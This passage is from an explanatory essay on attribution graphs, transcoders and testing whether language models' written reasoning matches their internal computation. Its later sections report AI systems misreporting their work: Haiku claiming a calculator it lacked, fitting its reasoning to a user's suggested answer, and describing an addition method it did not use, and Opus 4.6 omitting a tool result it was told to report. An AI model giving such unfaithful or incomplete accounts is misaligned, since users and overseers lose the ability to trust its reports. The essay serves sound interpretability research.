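- adds a correction to each MLP output, at every token and layer, equal to the difference between the true output and the transcoder's estimate.

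These corrections appear in the map as error nodes. If one component of the true MLP output is 10 and the transcoder's estimate is 8, the error node supplies the missing 2. An error node has no label and no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

With the corrections in place, the local replacement model reproduces every recorded activation and the final output exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always output zero would also give an exact match, because the error nodes would supply everything. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it elsewhere.

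### What an edge measures

The map itself is an attribution graph, a set of nodes joined by weighted arrows, or edges. It has four kinds of node:

- the tokens of the prompt;
- the active features at each token;
- the error nodes; and
- the likeliest next tokens, as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten.

The weight of the edge from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

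$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a Texas feature has a strength of 0.5. The edge weight is 2. If the Texas feature's other inputs add up to 1, its total input is 3, and two thirds of that came from Dallas. The feature is active if 3 is above its threshold.

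The edges into a feature always add up to its total input in this way, because everything between the two features is now linear. The transcoder has replaced the nonlinear MLP blocks, and the attention weights and rescaling factors are constants. The connection strength is itself a sum over the layers that the source writes to before the target:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

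The decoder vector is what the source feature writes at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention weights carry that vector to the target's token and layer. The encoder vector is the direction the target feature responds to. A single backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the compute needed for a graph grows with the number of active features. Some earlier methods switched features off one at a time and reran the model for each one.

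Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph had clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the three letters, but "National" had almost no influence. They suspect that it mattered mainly by affecting attention, which the graph leaves out.

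### Following influence back to the prompt

An edge covers a single step, but we usually want to know how much a token or feature affects the output through all paths combined. To calculate this, the researchers put the edge weights into a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source. They take the absolute value of each weight, so that inhibition counts as much as promotion, and then rescale each row to sum to 1, so that each entry is a source's share of the target's input.

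Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the influence along two-step paths, $A^3$ covers three-step paths, and so on. Adding up all of these gives the influence matrix:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forwards through the model, so no path can go on for ever.

Suppose the output in a graph gets 60% of its input from a feature F and 40% from an error node, while F gets 75% of its input from a token in the prompt and 25% from another error node. The path from the token through F to the output then carries 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% of the influence. The other 55% starts in error nodes that nobody can interpret, with 40% from the one attached to the output and 0.60 × 0.25 = 15% from the one that feeds into F.

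That 45% is the graph's replacement score, the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output without starting at an error node. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from tokens or features, and averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. If the output has a weight of 1 and F a weight of 0.60, the score is

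$$\frac{1 \times 0.60 + 0.60 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.60} \approx 0.66$$

Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 for the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder. They print these values next to a link to one graph, for the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", so they may not be averages. A per-layer transcoder of the same size scores 0.37 and 0.78.

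The two transcoders have similar completeness scores but very different replacement scores, probably because errors compound along a path. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features or tokens, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and only 41% after four. Per-layer graphs have longer paths. In another example, paths averaged 3.7 steps with the per-layer transcoder and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

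Both scores measure how much of the local replacement model's computation runs through readable parts. A transcoder could still score well if it reached its results by different steps than the original did.

### Pruning and labelling

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of that influence. They prune the edges the same way, with a threshold of about 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

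Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off, and Ameisen and colleagues say they set theirs by hand. The table shows how the threshold affects the graph for another made-up acronym, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Long prompts are harder to trace because the number of active features grows with the length of the text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of graph, traces back from only the 7,500 most influential features, since larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

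A person then has to work out what the remaining features represent. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words. Features in late layers tend to promote particular outputs, and the researchers give them names such as "say a capital". Features in between are more abstract and harder to interpret.

Several features often play the same part in a given answer, so the researchers group them into supernodes. In the "DAG" example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. These differences didn't matter because only the word's first letter, D, counted. Lindsey and colleagues similarly put a feature for law and government in Texas into their Texas group, although nothing in the Dallas prompt concerns law.

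This step takes a lot of judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it by clustering, but no method gave them all the groupings they needed. They left it to readers to decide whether their groups were sensible. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results.

### The Dallas graph

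Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Austin". After pruning and grouping, the graph for that token contains these paths:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin" features.
- "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through "Texas".

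According to the graph, the model both worked out the state and used a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they investigated.

This makes it harder to judge whether an explanation is faithful. If the model explained its answer as "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin", it would name a step that appears in the graph but omit a shortcut that also appears there. In the terms used for planted hints, the explanation would be true but incomplete.

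### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches the original model on one prompt but may reach its results differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by changing features inside the original model and observing the effects.

The researchers first inhibited each group of features in turn. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. These results fit two separate routes that meet at "Austin".

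A stronger test is to replace the intermediate step. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found California features where the Texas features had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model output "Sacramento". Other replacements worked the same way.

| City in the prompt that supplied the features | Features that replaced "Texas" | Output for the Dallas prompt |
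|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
| Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

Random damage to the model might well stop it from outputting "Austin", but it would be unlikely to produce the right alternative capital five times. Some replacements that didn't involve a US state needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this mechanism.

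Researchers can also use graphs to form hypotheses they didn't start with. Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the second line. They suppressed both features and added a "green" feature at various tokens, but the last word changed only when they did this at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

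### Why the tests still depend on the transcoder

These tests change transcoder features, which somewhat limits their independence as a check on the transcoder. When researchers "inhibit Texas", they subtract directions that the transcoder learned and that a person labelled. If those directions also carry other information, the test changes that too.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so applying a change to it separately at each layer could count the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values while the model runs. After that range, the original MLP blocks run normally. The attention weights stay fixed throughout.

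As a result, some predictions are almost certain to come true. Suppose a graph has feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the output. If researchers inhibit A, B is nearly guaranteed to fall, because the fall follows from the same transcoder weights that gave the edge from A to B. Ameisen and colleagues describe this result as coming "for free". The effects on C and the output do test the graph, because they depend on how the original model responds.

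The researchers also choose how far to change a feature and which range of layers to report. Turning a feature off is often not enough to change the output, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the acronym example, reversing the feature for the letter A had only a minor effect, and they had to set it to minus five times its original value to see a clear one. They suspect that such large changes are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. For each test, they usually report the range of layers that gives the largest effect.

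Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence. This seems right, because constrained patching doesn't guarantee that the original model will output "Sacramento". The swap is good evidence that the model's later layers can use a representation of the state to choose the capital. It doesn't show how much of the model's usual confidence in "Austin" comes through the Texas features and how much through the shortcut, because the researchers pushed the features well beyond their normal values.

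Ameisen and colleagues also tested more broadly whether influence in the graph predicts effects in the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured the change in the features downstream. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72. So a strong connection in a graph is usually real, though the two models' responses to a change differ more as the change passes through more layers.

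### Open tools

At first, few people outside Anthropic could check such results, because Haiku's weights and transcoder are private. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open library that builds, prunes and displays attribution graphs for open models, and runs interventions on them. Anyone can trace two small models on the website Neuronpedia without writing code.

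Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas test on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, and again found Texas features in the graph. Before the intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. They set the Texas features to minus four times their original values and the California features to ten times theirs, across layers 16 to 21. "Sacramento" became the most likely output at 30%, while "Austin" fell to 9%. The two-step route therefore occurs in models from more than one company.

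The library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4. Training the transcoders takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take over 3,800 hours. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers an open library for training them.

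*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that take images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to models that generate images. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses features that represent only the difference between a base model and a version trained to reason. The graph therefore shows what the extra training added, with the base model's own computation as background.

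### Tracing attention

The original graphs fix the attention weights, so they leave out why the model attends to one part of a question rather than another. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" led back to the letter B in the question and little further. The model had attended to the right option, but the graph did not show how it had identified that option.

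Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. An attention block consists of several heads, each with its own attention weights. Before the softmax function turns them into weights, a head's scores depend on just two vectors, one at the token that receives information (the query) and one at the token that supplies it (the key). If each vector is a sum of features with activations $f$ and directions $d$, then the score is also a sum, over pairs of features:

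$$x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, f_j \left(d_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is one of the head's matrices, $i$ runs over features at the query token, and $j$ runs over features at the key token. Sorting the pairs by size shows which ones contributed most to the head's attention. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so they know which heads are worth inspecting.

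In the multiple-choice example, the important heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. Kamath and colleagues confirmed its role by suppressing it there and adding it to other options. The graph suggests that this feature arises when features for 1945 as the year the war ended combine with features for the end of the war in the question. Error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers couldn't work out the mechanism in more detail.

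Researchers asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They expected the model to first retrieve the colour of bananas and then compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence that it did. Certain attention heads responded directly to the match between "banana" and "yellow", and others responded to the mismatch when the question said "red". Replacing the yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Most people would naturally explain the answer by saying that bananas are yellow, but that explanation might describe a retrieval step that never took place.

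Information can pass between two distant layers through an enormous number of sequences of heads, so Kamath and colleagues put features at every layer to break the paths into single steps. They used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream because the alternatives they tried led to larger errors. But these autoencoders don't replace the MLP blocks, so the edges that pass through those blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for very small changes to the prompt. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other tokens, which can matter just as much.

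### From one token to a whole answer

Each attribution graph explains the choice of a single token, and an answer may contain hundreds of tokens. One way to reduce the amount to read is to describe a whole turn of a conversation at once. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages.

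In one example, an assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The most active features from an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic. The most active turn-level feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is closer to what an overseer would want to know. However, turn-level features capture less detail. They identified a particular turn among ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary features.

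*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds attribution graphs from turn-level features. It trains an autoencoder with token-level and turn-level features together and tests the method on 300 conversations of two to six turns. The method did better on completeness and replacement scores than tracing ordinary token-level features and adding up the results for each turn afterwards.

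### Automatic annotation

Labelling by hand also limits how many answers anyone can trace. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes, but needs an hour or two to understand the graph as a whole. They got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they behave on a set of related prompts. In tests that replaced one entity with another, such as Dallas with Oakland, 64% of the early-layer features carried over to the new prompt. Later-layer features were more specialised for promoting a particular output.

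*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) describes a simpler approach, in which a language model labels and groups the features. For each feature in a graph of Gemma-2 2B, GPT-5 mini reads five texts that activate the feature and a list of the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then writes a description. The model uses these descriptions to sort the features into groups called supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features, and then merges or drops some groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

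The automatic groups were compared with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read the description of a supernode and chose which of ten features belonged to it. It was correct 81% of the time for the automatic groups, when these covered the top 50 features, and 67% for the human ones. In a similar test with passages of text, both scored about 82%. Groups that are tidy and easy to describe do well on these tests, but they may not fully capture what the model under study did.

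The test on capitals is more informative. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half with US states as the intermediate step and half with countries. The system produced a supernode for that step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the right features were present but the system missed them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none.

GPT-5 mini sees the prompt and the model's most likely outputs while it sorts the features, so it could use the fact that Dallas is in Texas to form a Texas group even if the features didn't support one. Patel and colleagues also intervened on the groups. Suppressing the intermediate step lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling it raised that probability, so the groups contained features that affected the answer.

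The result may not extend to questions where nobody knows the intermediate steps in advance. Earlier work had established much of the internal structure for arithmetic, but the automatic labels were too coarse to capture it. The system also ignores the edges between features and the layer and token where each feature is active, all of which human annotators use.

Patel and colleagues tried an open-ended search. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had a stronger model pick out ten for people to review, who judged two of them interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were already active, although the text hadn't mentioned water, and when the model was allowed to continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead, but they present no intervention on the river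 features in this case, so this remains a hypothesis.

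## Cases where the trace and the explanation were compared

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and told it to answer in one word. It answered "95". When they asked how it had got that, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95. But the attribution graph for the token "95" shows a different method, with two paths that run side by side:

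- The rough-size path has features for adding a number near 57. These feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates features for a sum near 92.
- The last-digit path has features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9. These feed a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates features for a sum that ends in 5.

Both paths are needed to get the answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

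The labels in this graph deserve more trust than most. The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits appears as a grid. The plot shows every sum of this kind that activates the feature, so the researchers didn't have to infer its label from a handful of texts.

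The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason to expect such entries. Before the threshold, a feature's input is the sum of what each number contributes, say $g(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)$. It follows that

$$g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)$$

Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Both terms on the left are then above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature will therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add up to 4 and 6. This means a network can't compute a feature for "the total is 5" directly from the two numbers. It needs a step in between, which the table entries provide.

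Anthropic's researchers tested the paths on the shorter prompt "calc: 36+59=". They set the features for a last digit of 6 to the negative of their usual value. This weakened the whole last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. It may have been adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they did the same to the features for a last digit of 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. So the last-digit path clearly affects the answer, but the graph doesn't fully predict how.

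The same 6 + 9 feature is active when Haiku completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although the text doesn't look like a sum. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the correct publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 features with features for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

These interventions used other prompts, so they don't directly test the conversation in which Haiku explained itself. However, the researchers also computed a graph for that conversation and found the same set of features behind "95".

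### The square root of 0.64

Haiku explained its sum only after answering. Lindsey and colleagues also examined three chains of thought, which Haiku wrote before its final answers and could use to reach them.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph contains features for the square root of 64, and these lead to the digit 8 in 0.8, so Haiku actually computed the root that its written reasoning required.

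The researchers also varied the answer that the user suggested in the prompt. If Haiku had been fitting its reasoning to the suggestion, its working should have changed too. Haiku second-guessed itself along the way, but it always took the square root of 64 to be 8 and finished with the correct answer.

This is good evidence that one written step was faithful, but the graph doesn't show whether all the other sentences in the chain were. The model has presumably memorised that the square root of 64 is 8, but how it knows this matters little because the text makes no claim about it.

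### A calculator that wasn't there

Another problem required cos(23423), which Haiku can't compute directly. Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator, but it had no access to one. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was probably guessing. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without caring whether it is true.

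The developer knows which tools the model has, and so knows without a graph that the calculator was fictional. The graph helps show whether Haiku did some other calculation and misdescribed it. The evidence on this is weaker than in the square-root case, where finding the features showed that a step took place. Failing to find a calculation shows only that none ran through the parts of the model that the graph covers, and the researchers say they can't rule out one they couldn't see.

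They also point out that a guess needn't be uninformed. Cosines of random angles cluster near 1 and −1, with about 29% above 0.9 or below −0.9, although these values make up only 10% of the possible range. A model that had learned this pattern could favour certain digits without calculating anything about 23423, but that still wouldn't match Haiku's description of what it was doing.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

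In a third problem, Haiku again needed cos(23423), and then had to multiply it by 5. This time the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, and 5 × 0.8 is 4.

Haiku's written reasoning goes from the cosine to the answer, but in the graph the model works backward from the user's answer to get 0.8. Features for "4" combine with features for "5" and "divide by 5" to activate a feature for 4/5 = 0.8, which promotes the digit 8. The "5" features draw on both the problem itself and Haiku's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". Checking the number might not reveal the problem, because cos(23423), with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

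Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features in this chain, and each time the later features became less active. Inhibiting the "4/5 = 0.8" features, or the ones that promote an 8, made a response beginning with 8 less likely. Inhibiting "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved the response away from 0.8.

The researchers then changed the answer that the user suggested. Haiku consistently produced a chain of thought that ended at the new suggestion, unlike with the square root. This test, which doesn't require access to the model's internals, shows that the suggestion determined the conclusion. The graph also shows how the model reached it.

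In the Houston example, behaviour alone could not show whether the model had adopted the professor's answer first and found reasons for it afterwards. In the cosine example, however, interventions on the original model support a specific mechanism.

The graph doesn't show why Haiku used the suggestion. The researchers suspect that features related to flattery or to the use of hints are involved, but this kind of graph doesn't explain why the model attends to some tokens and not others. They also chose an artificial problem and had a good idea of what they would find, whereas an auditor reading an ordinary chain of thought usually won't know which step to suspect.

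### A tool result that the model passed over

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more recent case, from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, a user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code-execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492.

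The setting made this omission easier and more serious. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but it also instructed the model to report results accurately. A user would naturally assume that 491 was the tool's result.

The researchers got their first hypothesis from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that turns activations into text and back. According to its descriptions, Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool, then went back to that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph built on sparse-autoencoder features. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was still reading the problem. When Opus wrote its final answer, it attended to both this earlier result and the tool's output, where an "ends in 92" feature was active, but the earlier result had the stronger influence.

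The autoencoder's text also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive the user. The timing makes a plan less likely but can't rule one out, because the autoencoder may have missed signs of a plan at earlier tokens, and its descriptions often contain false details.

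The graph supports the claim that the model had its own answer early on and reported it over the tool's. The researchers describe no experiment in which they suppressed the "ends with 91" features to see whether Opus would then report 492, so this case has weaker support than the cosine case. The graph also doesn't show why the earlier answer had more influence. The model might favor its own arithmetic over any tool's result, or only over a result that looks wrong. If the latter, ignoring the tool was sensible, and the only fault was not telling the user.

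### Where the written steps and the computation agree

All of these examples except the square root are mismatches, but researchers pick cases like these because they are interesting, so they don't show how often written reasoning reflects what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues say that theirs are examples of what can happen and are not a representative sample.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic study, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave nine open models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, thousands of small problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out their reasoning. A model would copy the equations, write "B = 5", substitute this to get "A = 1 + 5", and finish with "A = 6". The researchers wanted to know when the numbers 5 and 6 first appear inside the model.

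They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from an activation. A probe here takes the activation $h$ at one token and one layer and picks the digit with the highest score:

$$\text{predicted digit} = \underset{d \,\in\, \{0, \dots, 9\}}{\arg\max}\; (W h + b)_d$$

For each variable, the researchers trained a separate probe at every token and layer on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 more. No equation occurred in both sets, so a probe couldn't do well by memorising that 2 + 3 makes 5. If a probe is accurate at some token, the activations there already contain the value in a form that is easy to extract.

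The table gives the best accuracy that any probe reached before the written reasoning began and after it. Each range covers the nine models.

| Value | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| B, the intermediate result | 29–67% | 95–100% |
| A, the final answer | 18–26% | 93–100% |

Probes could typically decode each value only a few tokens before it appeared in the text. The models therefore had not worked out the final answer when they started writing. But the probes could partly decode the intermediate result before then, so the models may have made some progress on it while reading the problem.

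A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kudo and colleagues also ran interventions. They recorded activations from one problem and inserted them while the model was solving a second, replacing four layers at a time across one equation. When they replaced activations within the written reasoning, the final answer often changed to that of the first problem. Replacing them within the question had little effect. Each step depended mostly on the most recent line that contained the number it needed. To write "A = 1 + 5", for example, the model relied on the line "B = 5" rather than on the original equations.

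The researchers conclude that the chain of thought faithfully reflects the model's computation, at least on these problems. This is in one respect stronger evidence than the square root case, because it covers thousands of problems and several families of models. But it applies to a narrower kind of faithfulness. The researchers tested whether the answer depends on the text, and deliberately left open whether the model's state before it starts writing determines the text. They also fixed the surrounding text during their interventions, so the model could not write different reasoning. And they chose problems that require written steps, noting that models may well settle on an answer in advance when they can get it from general knowledge, as other studies have found.

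The probes also don't show how a model gets from "2 + 3" to "5". The model could use the same sort of table as Haiku without making the written reasoning false, because the text gives only the result of each step. Haiku's explanation of 95 could more easily be false because it describes what happened within a single step.

### Four kinds of mismatch

The four mismatches differ in what is wrong with the text and in what someone would need to find the problem without looking inside the model.

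| Mismatch | Case | What could reveal it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Invented step | Haiku claims to use a calculator | A list of the tools it can use |
| Reversed order of reasoning | Haiku derives the cosine from the suggested answer | Changing the suggestion |
| Omitted factor | Opus leaves out the tool's result of 492 | The tool's log |
| No access to the method used | Haiku describes carrying the 1 | Probably nothing |

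*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) sorts such cases differently, into two categories: reasoning constructed to justify an answer already chosen, and steps that look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. The cosine with the suggested answer belongs in the first category and the imaginary calculator probably in the second. The addition case fits neither very well. Haiku's explanation didn't support an answer that contradicted the evidence, and the method it described is a valid way to get from the question to 95.

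Barez and colleagues treat the addition case as a "latent shortcut", where the text leaves out a method the model used. They consider such text incomplete but not false, and say it may still be useful if someone checks it. They regard the suggested-answer case as much worse, because the text describes a decision process the model didn't use. They also say that only methods with access to a model's internals can detect latent shortcuts. This seems right for the addition case. Haiku's explanation is coherent and its answer is correct, so no obvious change to the question would expose the mismatch.

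But "incomplete" seems too generous. If Haiku had written only that 6 + 9 ends in 5, its explanation would have been true but would have left out the rough-size path. Haiku also wrote that it carried the 1 and added the tens, and the graph shows no such steps. "Incomplete" better describes the explanation in the Dallas example, which leaves out a shortcut and gives only one of the two routes the model used.

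*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) distinguishes unfaithful reasoning, where the text doesn't reflect the model's process, from motivated reasoning, where the process aims at a conclusion chosen in advance. Reasoning can be either one without the other, but Haiku's reversed reasoning was both. If Haiku had written "you got 4, so the cosine must be 0.8", its reasoning would have been just as motivated, but the text would have been faithful and the user could have seen the problem at once.

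### Does Haiku know how it adds?

"No access to the method used" is already an interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues observed a method and a description that didn't match it, and inferred that Haiku has no "metacognitive" insight into its ability to add. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Haiku reached 95 by combining a rough size with a last digit, without carrying.
2. When asked how it reached 95, it described carrying, which is a different method.
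3. If Haiku had access to the method it used, it would have described that method when asked.
4. Therefore, Haiku doesn't have access to the method it used.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Haiku explained itself in a later turn, after it had finished the sum. Attention still gave it access to the earlier activations, including the features for 6 + 9 and for a sum near 92, but it is unclear whether Haiku used them when it wrote the explanation.

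The published graph doesn't show whether the explanation drew on the earlier computation, because the researchers traced the token "95" and not the words that followed. If a graph for the word "carried" led back to general features for explaining arithmetic, and not to the features that produced 95, that would be fairly direct evidence that the explanation didn't draw on that computation.

Even a model with access to its method might not have described it in the later turn. People who ask how someone got 95 often want to check the answer, and the school method helps them most. The researchers also asked Haiku to be brief, which makes a stock answer more likely. A single exchange can't show whether a model is unable to report its method or is giving the expected kind of reply. Asking in many different ways, including directly whether it had estimated the size of the total, would help.

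The timing also matters because Haiku had to answer in one word, so it couldn't write down a carry and then use it. If it had worked through the sum in text first, the same description might well have been true. In the problems Kudo and colleagues studied, the models did use the intermediate results they wrote down.

"Carried the 1" might describe the calculation at another level, as a summary of what the two paths achieve together. Barez and colleagues provide a standard for judging this. They count an explanation as faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction of the computation. It may leave out detail, but it must identify the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they relate.

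By that standard, part of Haiku's explanation holds up. It did combine the 6 and the 9, using something like the addition table that people memorise. But its description of carrying does not match the graph. Carrying makes the tens digit depend on whether the ones add up to 10 or more, whereas in the graph the tens digit comes from the rough-size path, which gets to about 92 without the last-digit path. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the last-digit features, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, as one would expect if nothing was carried.

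That isn't conclusive, because the altered answers, 98 and 91, both still begin with 9. If the model was adding 9 to itself when it answered 98, the school method would have carried a 1 there too, since 9 + 9 is 18. A sharper test would replace the features for 6 + 9 with features for 2 + 3. Both totals end in 5, but only 6 + 9 produces a carry. The answer should then drop to 85 if Haiku carries, or stay at 95 if it combines a last digit with a rough size.

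If "carrying" meant any method that produces the right tens digit, the explanation would apply to every system that adds correctly, including a pocket calculator, and we would learn nothing from it about how Haiku adds.

**The graph may be incomplete.** The first premise includes the claim that Haiku did not carry a digit, which has the same weakness as the claim that it didn't calculate the cosine. A carrying process could run through the error nodes or through changes in attention, which the graph treats as fixed. The unexpected answer of 91 suggests that the graph is missing something.

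The evidence is still stronger in the addition case than in the cosine case. The researchers found no calculation behind the cosine answer, so the model could have done one that they didn't detect. For addition, they found a method that can produce the answer and showed that changing parts of it changes the result. Earlier studies of neurons rather than transcoder features also found models adding with parallel rules of thumb for size and last digit, so the pattern is probably not just a product of the transcoder. Haiku's explanation would be true only if the model also carried digits, through parts that none of these methods detected. That is possible, since models often use several routes at once, but there is no positive evidence for it.

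Haiku therefore probably didn't carry the 1, and it probably described a method it hadn't used. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a model with access to its method would have reported it. Even if that assumption is right, the conclusion covers only one sum by one model from 2024. The evidence strongly supports the claim that Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. It is a reasonable hypothesis that Haiku doesn't know how it adds, but the claim that language models don't know how they work would need much more evidence.

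### Learning to calculate and learning to explain

Lindsey and colleagues think the gap arises because a model learns to explain and to calculate in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating the human-written explanations in its training data, and people explaining how to add two-digit numbers usually describe carrying. Its ability to add comes from adjustments to its parameters whenever its predictions are wrong. These adjustments favour whatever internal steps lead to the right number, whether or not anyone has written them down.

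Ordinary training on text doesn't involve comparing a model's explanation with the method it used, so it puts no particular pressure on the model to connect them. For example, when a model is asked how it added two numbers, a sentence about carrying is a good prediction of what a person would write next, no matter how the network adds.

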